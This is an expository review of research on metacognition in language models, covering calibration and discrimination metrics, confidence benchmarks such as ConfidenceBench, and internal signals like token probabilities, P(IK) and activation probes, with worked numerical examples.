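# Self-knowledge and meta-reasoning in AI systems: how models judge their own beliefs, their sources and their progress

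## What it means for an AI system to know what it knows

Metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Students use it to judge when they know a chapter well enough to stop studying, and doctors use it to recognise when a case is outside their experience and they should call a colleague. In artificial intelligence, the term refers to a system's ability to estimate how likely its answers are to be right and use that estimate to decide whether to answer, look something up, try another method or admit ignorance. Most current research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text and increasingly carry out tasks with search engines and other software. These models can give false answers as fluently as true ones, so users can't judge which answers to trust by how fluent they are.

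Suppose a user asks a model when a particular bridge opened. The model recalls 1932 from its training, then searches the web and finds three pages that give the year as 1934. The writers of two of those pages copied the date from the third, so the three pages amount to one independent piece of evidence. The model's memory could come from a better or a worse source than the date on the pages. To answer sensibly, the model needs to estimate how far to trust its memory for such dates and how far to trust the pages, and it needs a way to turn both estimates into a decision.

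### Monitoring and control

Psychologists worked out the basic terms long before language models existed. John Flavell, who brought the word "metacognition" into use in the 1970s, described metacognitive knowledge as what people know about themselves as learners and about which strategies suit which material. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described a thinking system with two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising a list of words or searching memory for a name. The meta level holds a simplified model of what the object level is doing and how far it has got. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level, which updates that model. Control is the flow from the meta level down to the object level, which starts a process, lets it continue, changes it or ends it.

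Control alone gives a system no information about its own workings, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, since a system could have full information about its workings but be unable to influence them.

A student preparing for an exam sets a target level of mastery, judges how well they have learned each item, and compares the two. If an item falls short, the student spends more time on it or tries another strategy; if it meets the target, the student moves on. In one experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but the students recalled 49% on the test. Motivation may explain some of the shortfall, but Nelson and Narens also point to a fault in monitoring, because people may judge an item by what is still in short-term memory, which will have faded by the test.

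Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument. Their approach is like that of a specialist in optics who studies a telescope to find out where it distorts, whereas early astronomers trusted what they saw through it. The same approach makes sense for language models. When a model outputs a confidence of 90%, that number is behaviour to compare with results, and even a distorted number matters if the system acts on it.

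### How a language model produces an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model produces text. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations called layers transforms these lists and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" almost none. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

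For the bridge, the model might put 70% on "1932" as the next token and 15% on "1934". These probabilities may give some sign of how reliable an answer is, but they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which depends on phrasing as well as on fact. A model that is sure of the year may still split its probability between "1932" and "May 1932".

Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection of documents. This training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Model memory is what the model has learned and holds in its weights. Context is what the model receives when someone uses it, such as the request, documents and search results. In the bridge case, 1932 comes from model memory and 1934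 from the context.

### In what sense a model has beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. Critics who deny this, they say, confuse a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in many matters because doing so helped. Predicting text well might likewise favour an internal record of which statements are true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests, each a matter of degree, for calling such a record belief-like. It should be accurate where the model has had the chance to learn, be coherent across logically related statements, work uniformly across subjects, and be used by the model in producing its output.

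Behaviour offers another test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number, standing for a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many differently worded prompts. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Every case came with 16 prompts, of which thirteen called for a yes-or-no decision and three for a judgement of probability. For a decision *a* and a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, their statistical model is

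logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). A stronger belief therefore always makes the matching action more likely, and α and β fix the point at which the model switches from no to yes. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were far less coherent. Some required a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the decision as a bet than when it presented the same payoffs as penalties for error. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, the answer to one question, how probable the event was, had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

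*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Freedman and Toni, in which the probabilities that models reported broke basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that human judgements break them too, and that a belief can be real enough to predict behaviour even if each report of it is noisy. Their own test covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts, and a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to use the word "belief". The test supports using the word in a functional sense, meaning that a capable model acts as if it held a degree of belief. It does not show that the belief is correct or that the model can tell when it is wrong.

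Beliefs in this sense also depend on the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had a model write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, the line it followed accounted for about half the variation in its later probabilities. So even if a model's weights favor the answer 1932, the model may not believe it in a particular run after reading three web pages.

### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

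Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data or the question and which more knowledge would not remove. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the uncertainty from an ambiguous prompt as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not tell which meaning the user intended. Retrieving documents, by contrast, can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

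Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty no longer holds once a model can converse with users. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty looks irreducible because release dates differ, but the model can remove it by asking which country they mean. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict in simple cases. When a learner has concluded that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the two terms useful, for example in choosing training data, as long as researchers define them each time.

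The bridge question could be ambiguous in this way. Perhaps traffic first crossed in 1932 and the official ceremony took place in 1934. Both dates would then be right, and it would be useful to give both or ask which one the user wants. Researching the pages' reliability further would be wasted effort.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, sort uncertainty by what a system should do about it. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should search for the answer or decline to give one. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user to clarify, and if several answers are correct, it can give any of them. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one for each situation, and tested 16 methods of estimating confidence on five models, including GPT-4.1. They scored each method by how well it picked out the bad answers, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is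 no better than chance. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single right answer and 0.26 on questions with several. Some other methods go wrong on requests such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", because a well-informed model divides its probability between two correct names and so appears unsure. All 16 methods did worse when the kinds of uncertainty were mixed, and none scored above 0.43 with all three present, which makes a single confidence score of this sort a poor guide to which action to take.

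### Four requirements

A model that handles the bridge question well meets four requirements, and it can fail any one of them while meeting the others. First, it needs an internal signal of reliability, some feature of its computation that differs between correct and incorrect dates. The signal might be the probability the model gives to "1932", or a pattern in its activations that researchers can read with a probe, a small classifier trained for that purpose. If the model gives 95% to every date it recalls, true or false, no later step can identify which ones the user should doubt.

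It also needs a report that reflects the signal. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies in which token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the same models stated in words. Post-training may be part of the cause, because human raters tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. A model could therefore have a weak signal for 1932 and still write, without qualification, that the bridge opened in 1932. It could also use a stock phrase such as "I am fairly sure" that has no connection to any internal state. The experiments on introspection test whether a model's report is ever caused by the state it describes.

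Nelson and Narens were thinking of a learner who has only their own memory to judge. A model with a search engine must also judge outside sources. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, point out that even young children track whether an informant has been right before and has a conflict of interest. In the bridge example, the model has to notice that the three pages share a sentence, or a misspelt engineer's name, and count them as one source. It should also consider that its own memory may come from a similar page in its training data.

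Finally, the estimates have to change what the model does. If the model is unsure of its memory of the date and the pages trace back to one anonymous author, it should look for a separate record, such as a newspaper from the time. If the user only wants a rough idea, 1934 with a caveat may be enough. Theories of rational computation weigh the expected gain from more searching against the time and computation it would take. There is little evidence that models adjust their behaviour in this way reliably. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Yale University, describes studies in which models predicted their own success better than chance but seldom adapted their behaviour to the prediction. In another study, a probe improved decisions about when to use a tool, but a mechanism the researchers had added acted on the signal, rather than the model's own judgement.

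### Is metacognition the main shortfall?

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI has become smart faster than it has become wise, and that the gap lies mainly in metacognition. They start from problems that calculation cannot solve, because the values at stake cannot be put on one scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal procedures. These strategies conflict, as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost", so people also need metacognition to find the information the strategies require, choose among them and check that the result makes sense.

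The claim is only about perspectival metacognition, which they call "the current weak link for wise AI". This is the coordination of different viewpoints, and it includes intellectual humility and a readiness to defer to those who know better. Checking one's memory for a date doesn't count, since a date is simply right or wrong, but deciding whether to defer to the web pages is closer.

As evidence they cite models that invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and that misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. They offer two explanations. The first is that training usually rewards the output, so a model can be rewarded for a good answer reached by bad reasoning. The second is that within a single pass through the network, later layers send nothing back to earlier ones, which leaves little room for a model to review its own processing. The second explanation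 seems weaker, because each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model that reasons in text before answering can review its earlier steps. Some of the evidence is also becoming outdated. According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how it had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, an ability that the earlier GPT-4o lacked. The argument that metacognition is the main weakness, rather than one of several, rests more on an analogy with human wisdom than on any experiment that compares these weaknesses.

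Metacognition is also hard to test because researchers do not agree on what the word means. Liu and colleagues found no clear definition in research on language models, and several incompatible uses. One group uses it to mean a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations. Another uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third requires a model to visibly change its strategy when the conditions of a task change and its performance would otherwise suffer. Many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model rereads its answer and revises it. A model that is wrongly certain the answer is 1932, and ignores all further evidence, would meet the second definition but fail the third.

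Steyvers and Peters attribute part of the disagreement over whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge to differences in method. Researchers who read a model's token probabilities and researchers who ask it how sure it is can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

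## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Confidence can match correctness in two ways, so researchers can disagree about the same set of confidence figures. A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

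Whether calibration or discrimination matters depends on the use. A patient who reads that a diagnosis is 90% certain needs that number to be calibrated. An editor with time to check ten claims out of a hundred needs only discrimination, because they can check the ten the model is least sure of.

### The formulas

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

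ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The formula doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers often also subtract accuracy from average confidence over the whole test. A positive result means overconfidence.

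The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between each stated probability *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

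*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. This also makes the rule usable as a reward in training. ECE lacks the property. A model that states its overall accuracy for every answer gets an ECE of zero without knowing anything about any particular answer.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

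AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score mixes both properties with accuracy. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) separates them with a decomposition that goes back to Murphy:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

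The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as confidence separates answers into groups that differ more in accuracy. Base-rate uncertainty is acc(1 − acc), where acc is the overall accuracy. In that study, some ways of scoring confidence had high resolution but poor Brier scores because their calibration errors were large.

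### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on six answers, five of which are right, and 80% on the other four, one of which is right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 89% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2875 |
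| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 |

Model B's 95% answers were right 83.3% of the time, a gap of 11.7 points, and its 80% answers were right 25% of the time, a gap of 55 points. Weighting these gaps by the share of answers at each confidence level, six tenths and four tenths, gives an ECE of 0.29. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the same confidence in eight and a lower one in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or 0.79. Model B's Brier score is 0.1292 (calibration error) − 0.0817 (resolution) + 0.24 (uncertainty). Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24.

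Model A scores better on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score, but model B is more useful to anyone who knows its record. A user who accepts only model B's 95% answers gets five right out of six, while no rule based on model A's confidence can do better than six out of ten. The user can also correct model B's numbers by reading 95% as 83% and 80% as 25%. If the pattern holds on new questions, this correction lowers model B's Brier score to 0.158. Relabelling cannot help model A, because it gives every answer the same number.

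Both kinds of model exist in practice. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small personal project, found that ECE alone ranked GPT-4o as best calibrated because the model's flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. In results that Steyvers and Peters present, the older GPT-3.5 looks more like model B, with clear overconfidence and an AUROC of 0.778.

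A model's confidence can also be well calibrated on average and still violate the laws of probability. A bridge is at least as likely to have opened in the 1930s as in 1932, so a coherent model should never assign lower confidence to the broader claim. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, models that appeared well calibrated assigned lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time.

### Adjusting for ability at the task

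AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself. Take the task of deciding whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, assumes that each sentence produces an internal reading on a single scale. Spoken and written sentences form two overlapping bell curves on that scale, and the observer picks a cutoff between them. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′, and researchers calculate it as

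*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of written sentences the observer calls written, the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences it calls written, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. When *d*′ is large, most right answers lie far from the cutoff and most errors lie near it. Confidence then separates them easily, and AUROC rises even if the observer is no better at judging itself.

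Meta-*d*′ corrects for this. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the decision, and a lower value means that some of that information was lost. Values above 1 are possible if the observer gains information between deciding and rating.

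Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences for each. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some information. AUROC followed *d*′ closely across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks while its M-ratio did not, which suggests that its self-assessment was equally efficient across tasks but some tasks were easier for it. In one comparison, where both the model and the task differed, Mistral judging whether sentences were spoken or written had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The two measures mostly agreed when Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task.

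The standard M-ratio assumes that the two bell curves have equal spread. Recent work has also challenged the belief that the ratio is fully independent of task ability and of a general tendency to be confident. The ratio also requires a choice between two options, which most questions to a chatbot do not offer.

An independent researcher, Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, withdrew a set of M-ratio results for this last reason. An earlier version of the paper had calculated M-ratios for open trivia questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which pins their ratio near 1 however well the model judges itself. The July 2026 version replaces the M-ratio with

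meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Across four small open models, this share ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3. It ranked the models in exactly the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions.

The withdrawal weakens the evidence for a larger reversal that Cacioli reported in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). Llama 3 answered 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects. Its self-assessment was best in science and worst in the arts by M-ratio, but AUROC gave exactly the opposite order for the four subjects. Storing the same model in a more precise number format moved the arts from last to first by M-ratio and left the AUROC order unchanged. These questions were also open-ended, and some *d*′ values were low enough to make the M-ratio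 unstable. Servajean and Servajean's two-choice comparison is therefore better evidence that the measures can disagree.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published a test in July 2026 that scores models on their stated confidence. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the authors keep private so that they can't end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

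- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The model picks one of four options and states the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. The prompt explains that 25 means a random guess. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Fifteen models took the test three times each, and one human volunteer took it once. The right-hand column of the table gives the Brier score that each would get by stating its overall accuracy for every answer, which is accuracy × (1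 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
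| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
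| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five models did worse than the calibrated guesser, even though all five answered more than half the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong.

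Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude was better at judging which of its answers were right. Claude's stated confidences improved its score by 0.079 compared with giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. The same improvement was 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the human volunteer, which was larger than for any model. Both models still scored slightly better than the volunteer because they answered more questions correctly.

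The leading model families differ more when they have to decide whether to stand by an answer. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), Cacioli asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw a wrong one than a right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came well behind Gemini on ConfidenceBench, withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Each model took the test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

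ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort and larger models both improve calibration. The support for effort comes from GPT-5, which scored 0.141 on the low setting and 0.117 on the standard one. The high setting scored 0.121, a difference from standard that is within the variation between runs, so the benefit may level off. On size, each Claude Opus model beat the Sonnet model of its generation, and the larger Gemini models beat the smaller ones. But the small GPT-5 Mini and Nano both beat the full GPT-5 on its low setting. Refusals complicate these comparisons, since the benchmark treats a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence and so protects a model from the penalty for a confident error. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%. Most refusals came on word lookup, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

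Models usually reported about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. It could also mean that the wording or the options hinted at some of the answers. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The difference of 0.002 between that score and the leading models' is too small to be meaningful. An earlier version of the test, on the Confidence Bench website, had 100 questions and a scale from −10,000 to 1,000. The human tester scored 397 on that version, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored −574. Models have probably narrowed the gap since then, but the questions and the scoring rule have also changed.

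### Difficulty and newer models

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easier science questions. To vary difficulty alone, the study had models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year margin, the models' estimates averaged 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%, and the models became underconfident as the margin widened.

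People show the same hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which harder questions lower accuracy directly, but confidence falls less because it is a noisy signal, so the gap between the two grows. A benchmark's choice of questions therefore partly determines whether a model appears overconfident.

The newest models in ConfidenceBench are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results for later models also vary with the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models an easy test of reading values from charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3% confidence on average.

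On very hard problems, a related model was far too confident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate the chance for each. It solved nine of the 87 valid problems, or 10.3%, but its average estimate was 61.7%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its estimates were still useful for choosing where to start, with an AUROC of 0.714, though that figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates also favours overconfidence, because it will tend to pick problems whose chances it has overestimated.

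Task difficulty explains only part of the gap between confidence and correctness. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. On one large project, both Sol and Opus 5 recognised that the work had gone badly but guessed that they had scored around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

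### How the scale and the grading change the result

Most studies ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, but models mostly repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those. Reasoning models may use the scale more finely. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time and reasoning models 61%, though the rate for individual reasoning models ranged from 18% to 99%.

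Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20, which raised every model's M-ratio, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Starting the scale at 60 gave worse results because models kept choosing numbers near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, one small model gave numbers clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is less certain than it appears from these figures. Dai and Wang calculate *d*′ from whether answers are correct, so Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio applies to their results too. ECE also improves with the shorter scale, but much of that improvement depends on how the answers are binned. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE on general knowledge falls from 0.115 to 0.082 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with an equal number of answers in each bin.

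Mistakes in processing the answers can have larger effects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli compared 33 models by subject and at first described GPT-oss-120B as having an unusual pattern of self-monitoring, with an AUROC of 0.530. But the software had filled in 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence values with a default of 50. The corrected version leaves those values out.

Grading errors also affected Cacioli's study of trivia questions. The automatic grader often rejected a correct answer if the model put it in a longer sentence, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Before the correction, Mistral's confidence was the most informative about its errors among the four models, and less accurate models had more informative confidence. With better grading, Mistral fell to third, and the link with accuracy weakened on one set of questions and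 disappeared on the other.

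## Signals inside a model that it does or does not know

Right and wrong answers differ in measurable ways before a model states any confidence. Researchers look for these differences in token probabilities, activations, or how much the answers vary when the model is asked the same question several times. These signals take different amounts of computation to measure, and each misses certain errors.

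### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The model computes this number anyway, although companies that sell access to a model don't always reveal it. For an answer *s* to a prompt *x*, it is the product of the token probabilities, which researchers usually write as a sum of logarithms:

log P(*s* | *x*) = Σᵢ log P(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

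The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, even if no single word is in doubt. Many studies therefore divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found this correction useful in practice but saw little theoretical justification for it.

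Dividing by length does not help when the model splits its probability between several phrasings of one answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, because the model only has to output a letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights on such questions. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities for the letters. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because the model was biased against choosing it. Comparing options is apparently easier for a model than judging that all of them are wrong.

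Post-training can distort token probabilities by pushing them towards whatever earns the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that a post-trained model looked badly calibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. The division flattens the probabilities without changing which option ranks first, so the model had kept much of the underlying information. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that rescaling could not repair. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

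### Asking the model whether its answer is true

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then put the question and that answer into a new prompt with two options, (A) True and (B) False. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). Computing P(True) takes one more short run of the model.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples of answers and their correct labels, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for computer programs and mathematical word problems than for short answers. Models were worse at judging their own answers than options that people had written, perhaps because a model tends to produce answers it already rates as plausible.

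Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know". They collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of two thirds. They added an output to the model and retrained the whole network on these targets.

The largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks outside its training, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing short programs, 0.624 for mathematical word problems and 0.606 for completing stories. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The Brier score for arithmetic fell from 0.194 to 0.042 once training included arithmetic. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a useful hint, even though the training had included neither.

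A high P(IK) doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows anything. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

### Probes on activations

Unlike training for P(IK), a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind takes the list of activations *h* at one layer, often at the last token of the answer, and computes

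*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. This requires questions with known answers and access to the activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra compute to use, because it needs only one run of the model.

A probe can learn a pattern that separates right from wrong answers in its training questions but not in others. For example, if the model did badly on one topic, the probe might detect that topic. Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on 400 questions from one dataset and found that the probes did worse on questions from another. This is a serious limitation because people most need a warning when a question is unlike the ones the developers tested.

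### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe's success does not show what it has detected. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified one likely part of what probes detect, a signal that the model recognises a name. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and can often tell what a feature responds to.

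Ferrando and colleagues first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature they then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

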